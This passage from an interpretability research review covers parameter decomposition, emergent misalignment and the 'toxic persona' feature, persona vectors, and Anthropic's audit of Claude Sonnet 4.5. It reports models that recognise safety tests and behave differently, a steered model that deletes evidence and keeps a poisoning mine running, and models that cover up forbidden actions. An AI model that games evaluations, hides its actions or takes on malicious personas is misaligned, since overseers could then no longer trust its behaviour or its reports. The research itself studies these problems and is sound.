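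To avoid the other two faults, SPD learns the causal importance $g$ of every subcomponent on every input. A tiny network predicts it from one number, which measures how strongly the current activations point along $V_c^l$. An importance of 1 means the output needs the whole subcomponent, while 0 means that removing any amount of it should change nothing.

SPD tests these predictions by multiplying each subcomponent by a random mask:

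$$m = g + (1-g)\,r$$

Here $r$ is a random number between 0 and 1. If $g=0.2$ and $r=0.5$, then $m = 0.2 + 0.8\times 0.5 = 0.6$, and the network runs with 60% of that subcomponent. Other values of $r$ give masks between 0.2 and 1. A subcomponent with $g=1$ always stays whole, and one with $g=0$ can shrink by any amount. Over many draws, training samples the combinations of removals that APD's theory required but APD never sampled during training.

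The full loss has four parts:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{faithfulness}}+\beta_1\mathcal{L}_{\text{recon}}+\beta_2\mathcal{L}_{\text{layerwise}}+\beta_3\mathcal{L}_{\text{importance}}$$

- **Faithfulness** makes the subcomponents add up to the original weights, as in APD.
- **Reconstruction** measures how far the output moves when every subcomponent has a random mask.
- **Layerwise reconstruction** does the same with masks in one layer at a time, which makes the training signal less noisy.
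- **Importance minimality** adds up $|g|^p$ over all subcomponents, for some positive power $p$.

Without the importance penalty, SPD could set every importance to 1, and the masks would never remove anything. The penalty pushes importances toward 0, and the reconstruction losses push them back up wherever a removal changes the output.

### What SPD found in toy models

On the toy model with five features in two dimensions, SPD recovered the five directions with a cosine similarity of 1.000. Their lengths averaged 0.993 times the true ones, compared with 0.893 for APD. SPD's subcomponents have rank 1 from the start, so it needs no simplicity loss and avoids APD's shrinkage.

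Bushnaq and colleagues then inserted an identity matrix, which passes its input through unchanged, into the middle of the model. An SAE or a transcoder could keep splitting such a step into finer and finer features. SPD could have used 20 subcomponents for the identity matrix but used only two, the minimum for a rank-2 matrix. APD failed on this model.

Bushnaq and colleagues also returned to the network with 50 neurons and 100 functions. SPD split the matrix leading into the neurons into 100 subcomponents, one per function. It split the matrix leading out into 50 subcomponents that were nearly all active together, in effect a single component. APD had divided that second matrix into 100 pieces, which they now blame on a badly chosen number of active components. SPD also worked when they spread 51 neurons over three layers, though the result depended on the random starting point.

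A reader objected in the paper's online discussion that SPD had explained only the easy half of this network. For the more interesting half, how 50 neurons send 100 results back out, SPD had returned the whole matrix. The reader added that the network was probably not computing in superposition anyway, as the work on compressed computation had shown.

One of the developers replied that a network doing so many computations at once would probably use its output matrix as a single transformation, since reading out each result separately would add a lot of noise. If so, SPD correctly left the matrix whole. The developer conceded that the network was a worse test than they had hoped. Testing on it can't settle the argument, because nobody knows the right decomposition for a network that really does compute in superposition.

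### Adversarial masks and a first language model

Random masks can miss the combinations that do the most damage. For example, two subcomponents might cancel each other out, so that removing both changes nothing but removing either one alone ruins the output. A method must find the harmful removals to detect that both matter. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Braun, Clive-Griffin, Sharkey and colleagues, 2026) therefore added an adversary to SPD. The resulting method, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), uses gradients to search for the masks that change the output most, within the limits set by each subcomponent's importance. VPD then trains the decomposition to withstand those masks as well as random ones.

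The team applied VPD to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters, leaving out the matrices that convert tokens to activations and back. Of 38,912 subcomponents, 9,972 stayed in use, and the model needed about 205 of them per token. Providing up to four times as many subcomponents barely changed the number in use. This supports January's claim that decomposing weights avoids the endless splitting of features, though only for one small language model. VPD also decomposed attention layers, which circuit tracing does not decompose. Many of the subcomponents there worked across several attention heads, the parallel units that make up an attention layer.

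The reconstruction was much less complete than these counts suggest. With every subcomponent switched on, the decomposed model predicted text as well as the original had after 82% of its training. With only the subcomponents whose importance was above zero switched on, that figure fell to 12%. The decomposition performed fairly well when the adversary searched for bad masks for 20 steps, but its performance collapsed at 160. The team does not think a decomposition should withstand every possible attack, but it has no exact standard for how much robustness is enough.

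In the post announcing *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, the team called its approach, VPD, more or less ready for models that people care about. A commenter doubted that VPD would find the most important circuits, because it favours subcomponents that matter on few tokens, and a circuit behind dangerous deception might be active much of the time.

VPD did poorly in an outside test on larger models. *Weights Read and Write Features* (Cao, Pruinelli and Thai, 2026) applied it to one weight matrix in each of three models. The researchers gave a language model four texts that activated one subcomponent and a fifth that activated a different one, and asked it to pick the odd one out. It picked correctly 37% of the time for GPT-2 Small, but only 20% for Gemma-2-2B and 22% for Qwen-3-8B, where guessing would give 20%.

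Their own method scored 68%, 62% and 57%. It ties each piece of the weights to a feature in the activations, and trains the pieces to reproduce the output of the matrix they come from instead of the whole model's output. It also drops the requirement that researchers can remove the unneeded pieces in any combination. That requirement was the main safeguard against decompositions that reproduce a network without explaining it. Cao and colleagues trained the VPD versions themselves, and better tuning might raise VPD's scores, but nobody has yet shown that VPD works at that size.

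### The toxic persona feature

*Emergent misalignment* occurs when further training on a narrow kind of bad answer makes a model malicious on unrelated topics. Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025 by training OpenAI's GPT-4o to write insecure code.

Wang and colleagues showed that the effect also occurs with training data other than code. They trained GPT-4o on 6,000 wrong answers in a single field, such as health, law or car maintenance. When a user asked for quick ways to make money, the model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank. Reinforcement learning that rewarded wrong answers had a similar effect on o3-mini, a reasoning model. Because a reward is a single number, it carries little information about how to be malicious, so the researchers suspected that training was drawing on something the model had already learned.

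They searched for it with an SAE:

1. They trained an SAE with 2.1 million features on activations from GPT-4o's middle layer, using pretraining text.
2. They ran the model on 44 test prompts before and after the bad training, and selected the 1,000 features whose average activity had risen most.
3. They steered the original GPT-4o with each of these features and kept the ten that produced the most misalignment while leaving at most 10% of answers incoherent.
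4. They read the texts that activated those ten most strongly.

The most powerful feature responded to quotes from morally questionable characters, and to jailbreaks that ask a model to play a role. Wang and colleagues named it the "toxic persona". Adding its direction made the original model misaligned, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the retrained models. Several of the other nine features were related to sarcasm. The researchers suggest that a model learns many kinds of character from its pretraining text, and that training on bad advice strengthens the characters who would give such advice, along with their other habits.

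This was a better use of SAEs than the probing tasks of February and March, because nobody had to name the concept beforehand. However, the search started from prompts known to bring out the misbehaviour, which an investigator may not have. When the team ranked features using only the fine-tuning data, the toxic persona feature and three sarcasm features were still in the top 100, but someone would have had to recognise them as the ones that mattered.

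The toxic persona feature also gave an early warning of misalignment. Its activity rose clearly when only 5% of the training data was bad, but the test prompts showed no misalignment until the share of bad data reached 25% for health advice and 75% for code.

The misalignment was easy to reverse. After 35 training steps of four correct examples each, the model trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 0.1% of the time if the examples were secure code, and 0.5% if they were good health advice. But the model retrained on health advice remained more likely to write insecure code. Unrelated good examples apparently reduced the broader misalignment more than the insecure coding.

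In December, OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* examined features that bad training had weakened, including one linked to the model's normal, explanatory tone. Restoring that feature by steering brought misalignment below 1% in every misaligned model tested, with less than 1% of answers incoherent. Steering the original model against such features had only limited success in making it misaligned. Unlike the toxic persona, which produces misalignment, these features seem to protect against it.

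*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) found similar features in four open models. Steering with single features produced misalignment rates of up to 62%. The team then searched a million web documents for text connected to those features and kept finding stories about villains and domination. This fits OpenAI's idea that the characters come from pretraining.

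### Persona vectors

Anthropic's method starts with a named trait, such as evil, sycophancy or hallucination (making up facts). Given the name and a short description, an automated system writes prompts that bring out the trait and others that bring out its opposite. The trait's vector is the difference between the mean activations in the two cases. This difference-in-means method had done well at detection in AxBench but poorly at steering.

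The researchers tested it on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, two small open models. Adding the vector for evil led a model to talk about unethical acts, and adding the one for sycophancy led it to flatter the user.

For monitoring, they measured how far the activations extended along a vector before the model began to answer. This predicted how strongly the answer would show the trait, so a developer could notice a shift in advance.

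They also trained the models on data that induced bad traits, including wrong answers to maths problems. Subtracting the vectors after training reduced the traits but made the models less capable. Adding them *during* training worked better. Because the added vector already supplies the trait that the data would induce, training shifts the weights less towards it. The developers remove the vector when training ends. Anthropic reported that this "preventative steering" kept behaviour good with little or no loss on MMLU, a general-knowledge test.

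The vectors could also pick out risky training data. The researchers took a large set of real chatbot conversations, estimated how much each would push a model toward a trait, and trained on the highest-scoring ones. Those conversations strengthened the trait more than random ones, even after a language model had removed the obvious examples. For instance, requests for romantic role-play activated the sycophancy vector.

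*Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (Tang, Murillo and colleagues, 2026) tested preventative steering on the same two models and a larger Qwen, with less favourable results. Training on bad data without steering raised the trait scores to between 89% and 100%. The table shows the scores at the strongest steering tested, and how often the models trained on hallucination data complied with harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard test.

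| Model | Sycophancy remaining | Hallucination remaining | Harmful compliance, without → with steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 27.9% | 94.6% | 61.0% → 22.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 59.8% | 77.3% | 72.3% → 4.4% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 76.4% | 70.0% | 91.2% → 6.3% |

Steering against hallucination thus changed how the models handled harmful requests far more than it changed hallucination. Much of this change may have restored refusals that training on the hallucination data had weakened. Steering for sycophancy had smaller and less consistent effects, and on Llama it raised harmful compliance from 8.2% to 11.9%. None of these changes showed up in MMLU scores. Each result comes from a single run, and stronger steering might have suppressed the traits further. Still, developers who check only the trait and general ability could miss a change in safety.

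Persona vectors also work better for some traits than for others. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) reports that the standard recipe could not extract vectors for some traits, although a vector from a related, retrained version of the model sometimes worked instead. Two traits could also interfere when combined, but only if both were easy to steer. The paper concludes that persona vectors are better described as a map of what training has encouraged or resisted than as a set of sliders for adjusting traits.

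## September to December 2025: model testing, sparse models and DeepMind's change of strategy

Over the summer, OpenAI and Anthropic had used directions in a model's activations to study how training changes its character. Anthropic used similar methods in September to check a model before releasing it. By December, researchers were arguing openly about whether to keep trying to reverse-engineer whole networks.

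- September: Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Sonnet 4.5 included what the company believed was the first audit of a frontier model's internals before release.
- 21 October: Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, explained how Claude 3.5 Haiku decides where to break a line of text.
- 29 October: Lindsey (2025), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested whether Claude models can report on their own activations.
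- November: OpenAI's Leo Gao and colleagues, in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), trained language models with most of their weights at zero.
- 1 December: Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, explained why Google DeepMind's interpretability team had moved away from full reverse engineering.
- 19 December: Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025) announced a new set of interpretability tools for the Gemma 3 models.

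### Testing a model that recognises tests

Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than earlier Claude models on safety tests, but it also remarked more often that a situation looked like a test. The UK government's AI Security Institute saw such remarks in 16.6% of its trials, compared with 3.5% for Claude Sonnet 4. If a model behaves well because it has recognised a test, it may behave worse in real use. Researchers can discard the transcripts in which the model mentions a test, but this doesn't remove any in which it recognises a test without saying so.

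Anthropic looked in the model's activations for signs that it recognized tests without saying so. Its researchers trained an SAE on the middle layer of a version from partway through post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. They then ranked the SAE's features by how much more active they were in the final version than in an early one on tests that tempt the model to misbehave. Several of the top ten were features for fake or fictional content. On one set of tests, the researchers measured activity only on the prompts, so the model's own remarks about testing could not explain the increase there.

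To find out whether this affected behaviour, they chose 14 directions that might represent recognising a test, and steered the model away from them. Ten were SAE features. The other four came from pairs of prompts. For example, they subtracted the activations on "The following is a real scenario" from those on "The following is a fictional scenario".

The main test used 100 "honeypots", invented situations in which the model could benefit from doing something wrong. The table compares it with two other tests.

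| Test | Mentions a test, without steering | Misaligned actions, without steering | Misaligned actions, worst result with steering | Misaligned actions, Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypots | over 80% | 0% | 8–9% | about 11% |
| Research sabotage | 100% | 0% | a few per cent | over 40% |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% | not reported |

On the honeypots, suppressing any of the directions made the model mention tests less often, but for most directions the rate of misaligned actions rose to 5% at most or did not rise. As a control, the researchers suppressed ten random SAE features at the same strength. Mentions of testing fell less than with the directions, and the model took no misaligned actions.

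In one honeypot, the model learned that it had shared company secrets with students and that it could delete the evidence without leaving a record. It normally refused, but with one of the test-related directions suppressed, it finished its routine work and deleted the files. Its normal refusal had not mentioned a test, which suggests that it may have refused partly because it recognized the test without saying so. Anthropic also considered the possibility that the steering had impaired the model's reasoning.

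An automated auditor also ran longer conversations with the steered model. Suppression mainly made the model more willing to follow harmful instructions, and did not lead it to pursue harmful goals of its own. In one case, the model kept a mine running at full production after learning that the runoff was poisoning people downstream. Anthropic suspects that recognising a test may simply remind the model of its ethical principles. The company compared the two versions and found no growth in features for deception or secrecy, though it says this doesn't rule out deception.

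The honeypot results therefore probably overstate how well Sonnet 4.5 would behave in a similar situation that it took to be real, though it is hard to tell by how much. The suppression with the most harmful effect removed most of the model's lead over Sonnet 4 on the honeypots, but little of its lead on research sabotage. The researchers also tuned the steering for the largest effect that kept the model coherent, and some directions may have mixed the recognition of tests with something related to ethics.

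The evidence is weaker without steering. The researchers took 1,000 honeypot responses from an earlier version of the model and excluded those that mentioned a test. Among the rest, the activity of four features for fake content and related themes predicted misaligned responses only slightly better than chance. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *Claude Sonnet 4.5* that the model had also improved in tests it could not have told apart from real use.

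The problem continued with later models. In October 2025, Anthropic withheld the full results of three families of tests for Claude Haiku 4.5 because the model had recognised them, according to a passage from its system card quoted by the software developer Simon Willison. In the 2026 system card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reported that the model mentioned tests significantly more often than its predecessors. Its internal representations appeared largely to distinguish tests from real use, but this had so far affected its behaviour only modestly.

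### How a model counts characters

Anthropic's first October paper studied a much simpler ability in far more detail. Many documents, such as old emails, break their lines at a fixed width. To predict the next break, a language model has to infer the width from earlier lines, count the characters in the current line and check whether the next word fits. If the width is 50 characters and the line already has 42, the remaining eight are too few for a space and the word "aluminum". The model's only input is a list of tokens of various lengths, with no image of the page.

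Gurnee and colleagues began with an attribution graph, in which features for the current position and the line width fed into features for the number of characters remaining. These combined with features for the next word to predict a line break. Across many texts, ten features tracked the position in the line, usually with two active at a time. For example, one was active between about 35 and 55 characters and another between 45 and 65.

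The overlap suggested that the ten features were pieces of something continuous. The researchers averaged the activations at each position from 1 to 150 and found that the averages formed a twisting curve, a kind of *manifold*. The model's estimate of the count corresponds to a point along the curve. Six dimensions captured 95% of the variation among the averages. The curve is a compromise between giving each count its own dimension, which would waste space, and putting all the counts on a straight line, which would make it hard for the model to tell nearby counts apart.

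To test whether the model uses the curve, the researchers changed the count it represented:

$$a_{\text{patched}} = a_{\text{original}} - \mu_{\text{original}} + \mu_c$$

Here $a$ is the activations on the prompt and $\mu$ is the average activations at a given count. The edit subtracts the average for the true count and adds the average for a different count $c$. Making this edit within the six dimensions was enough to change where the model broke the line. Removing those dimensions had a large effect only when the next token was a line break.

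The curve also explains how the model detects the end of a line. Some attention heads rotate the curve for one count until it lines up with the curve for the other at a fixed offset, so each head responds strongly when the difference between the current position and the line width falls within a certain range. Several heads with different offsets together give a precise estimate of the space left. An attribution graph alone could not have shown this, because circuit tracing takes attention patterns as given.

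Single features describe the process poorly because they break a simple operation, rotating a curve, into interactions among many small pieces. Gurnee and colleagues call this a "complexity tax". But they needed features to find the mechanism. They first tried without the graph and made little progress, because they trained probes for quantities that the model does not represent cleanly. The geometric description also took a lot of work, and this approach is straightforward only when researchers already know which continuous quantity to look for.

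T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* repeated the study on open models and found similar position features. Automatically generated labels often did not describe the features' role in counting, so someone searching by label could have overlooked them.

### Injecting concepts into activations

When a model describes its own workings, it may be making the description up, as Claude 3.5 Haiku did when it explained its addition. Lindsey's October paper tested whether a model's reports ever depend on the internal state they describe. It used *concept injection*, which means steering with a known concept. For example, subtracting a model's activations on ordinary text from its activations on text in capital letters gives a direction for capitals. Lindsey added such directions to a model's activations and asked the model about its internal state.

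Lindsey told the models that researchers might inject thoughts, and asked whether they noticed one. Asking what a model is thinking about would be a weaker test, because injecting the concept of love may simply push the model to write "love". When Lindsey injected the direction for capital letters, Claude Opus 4.1 immediately reported an injected thought that seemed related to loudness or shouting, before it had written anything from which it could have worked out the answer.

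Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected and named the concept about 20% of the time when it was injected at a suitable strength into the best layer, about two-thirds of the way through the network. Other models succeeded less often. None of the production models reported an injected thought in 100 trials without an injection, though a model with a false-alarm rate of one or two per cent could also produce no false alarms in that many trials.

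In a second experiment, Lindsey placed an unrelated word, "bread", in the model's reply and then asked about the word, rather than asking the model to examine itself. The model said the word had been an accident. But when Lindsey also injected the concept of bread into the activations before that word, the model accepted the word as intentional. Its answer therefore depended partly on its earlier activations, not just on the text of the conversation.

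The experiments can confirm only that a model detected an injection and named the concept. Other details in its report, such as a remark that the thought felt "overly intense", may be invented. Lindsey's definition of introspection also requires the model to form an internal representation of its own state before reporting it, and the paper offers only indirect evidence of that.

Later work supports the detection result more than the naming result. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the experiment on large open models. These detected that something unusual had happened, but often named a common, concrete concept instead of the correct one. Macar, Yang and colleagues, in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, found no false alarms across varied prompts and traced the detection ability mainly to post-training. Removing the directions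 associated with refusal improved detection by about 50%, so Lindsey's 20% may understate what models can detect.

### Training with most weights at zero

Gao and colleagues at OpenAI instead trained networks to be easier to understand from the start. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in each matrix and set the others to zero. In their sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand remained, so each neuron connected to only a few others.

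They then gave the models simple Python tasks, each with two possible answers. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that could still do it with every other part of the network fixed at its average activity.

One task was to end quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that began it, single or double. In the circuit, one neuron in the first layer detects quotation marks and another distinguishes the two kinds. In a later layer, an attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark, then copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the text, where the model produces the matching mark.

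*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* reports that, averaged over the tasks, circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than in dense models that predicted text about equally well. When the researchers deleted a circuit and left the rest of the network intact, performance on its task dropped severely, so the circuits were necessary for the tasks as well as sufficient.

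A follow-up paper, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), found understandable roles for a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse models, including the OpenAI coding model, but not in the dense models it tested. In a dense network, one weight can take part in many circuits and do something different in each.

At a fixed size, a model with more zero weights is easier to understand but predicts text less well. Larger models improve this trade-off, but Gao and colleagues found it hard to keep the circuits understandable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. A sparse model also needs roughly 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as a dense one of similar ability, which rules out building a frontier model this way.

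The researchers therefore also tried using a sparse model to explain an existing dense one. They trained the two together with *bridges*, linear maps that convert one model's activations into the other's at each layer. Training requires the text predictions to remain good when some layers come from the sparse model and others from the dense one. If this worked at scale, researchers could study a mechanism in the sparse model and test it in the dense one, but OpenAI's results were preliminary. Parameter decomposition starts from the dense network's own weights and doesn't need a second language model.

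### DeepMind's case for simple methods

DeepMind's team had cut back its SAE research in March. In December it said it had moved from "ambitious reverse-engineering" to what it called pragmatic interpretability, and urged other researchers to do the same. It now aimed to work directly on problems that matter for the safe development of AGI (AI that can do most of what people can), even when the work had little to do with a network's mechanisms.

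The team measures progress with *proxy tasks*, which have a checkable result and stand in for a larger goal. One example is finding a hidden goal that other researchers have trained into a model. An explanation of a network can seem convincing and still be wrong or useless, and a proxy task can help researchers discover this. The team's March test of SAEs on harmful intent had served this purpose.

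*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* also recommends "method minimalism", which means first trying prompting, steering, probing or reading the model's written reasoning, and developing something more complicated only if these fail. The post allows for curiosity-driven work, but advises researchers to set a time limit on it and check their findings on a proxy task.

Neel Nanda opened *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk given the day after the post appeared, with Anthropic's tests of Sonnet 4.5. They fit the argument well, since Anthropic had a practical question, whether the model behaved better because it recognised tests, and steering gave a useful answer without a full account of the mechanism. In the longer conversations, two directions increased several kinds of bad behaviour. One was an SAE feature, and the other came from two sentences, one describing the scenario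 as fictional and one as real. Unlike the simpler method, the SAE could also show which features had grown during training without anyone naming them first.

DeepMind continued to develop its older tools. Gemma Scope 2 provides SAEs for every layer of the Gemma 3 models up to 27 billion parameters, along with cross-layer transcoders. *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* says the release focuses more on chat models and includes a version of each SAE adapted to them. This addresses a weakness the team had found in March in the earlier SAEs.

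### The case for full reverse engineering

Leo Gao, who had led OpenAI's work on sparse models, defended the older goal in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. He argues first that knowing the mechanism makes it much easier to tell which explanation is right when several fit the same behaviour, as they might if a model were scheming. He compares this to inspecting a running program with a debugger instead of adding print statements and guessing from the output. His second reason is that future AI may differ greatly from today's models, and a method is more likely to keep working if researchers understand why it works.

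Anthropic's tests of Sonnet 4.5 support both Gao's first reason and DeepMind's position. Steering showed that certain directions affected the model's behaviour, but not whether they represented only the recognition of a test or also something about ethics. Anthropic said it did not yet understand the mechanism and suggested that circuit-finding methods might reveal it. However, the clearest circuits so far come from small models doing simple tasks.

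A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* objected to choosing research by its expected use. Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted how their theories would change the world, especially before developing them, and a rule that favours plans likely to work within ten years might have excluded both. This is a good argument for letting some researchers follow their curiosity, and DeepMind's post also allows for that. It is a weaker argument that reverse engineering in particular will produce such a theory.

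### Anthropic's change of priorities in 2026

A year after DeepMind's post, Anthropic announced a similar change. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update*, published on 3 December, that the team had long aimed to understand neural networks fully by breaking them into parts. Over the previous year, it had moved towards work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Lindsey adds that complete explanations had proved difficult and that Amodei's 2027 goal of detecting most problems in models was now close.

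One reason for the change is that models increasingly solve problems without writing out their reasoning. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at this than earlier Claude models, so developers who read its output may miss more. Anthropic has also had to investigate incidents, including cyberattacks by AI systems on real people and computer systems, and attempts by models to cover up forbidden actions. Investigators often need to know what was happening inside the model when it acted.

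Tools that translate activations into text have made more progress than efforts to explain models completely. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that uses two copies of the language model under study. One copy turns a set of activations into a written description, and the other tries to rebuild the activations from that description. Training rewards accurate rebuilding. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the descriptions revealed that the model had sometimes recognised a test without mentioning it. The researchers checked these findings with other methods.

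The training does not directly reward descriptions for being true. In *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, Yogesh objects that the copy writing the descriptions can make up the thoughts that developers want to monitor. Yogesh argues that researchers should commit either to understanding the machine or to improving a measured result, and that DeepMind's approach tries to do both. Anthropic already bases monitors for production models on tools of this kind, but Lindsey says the tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.
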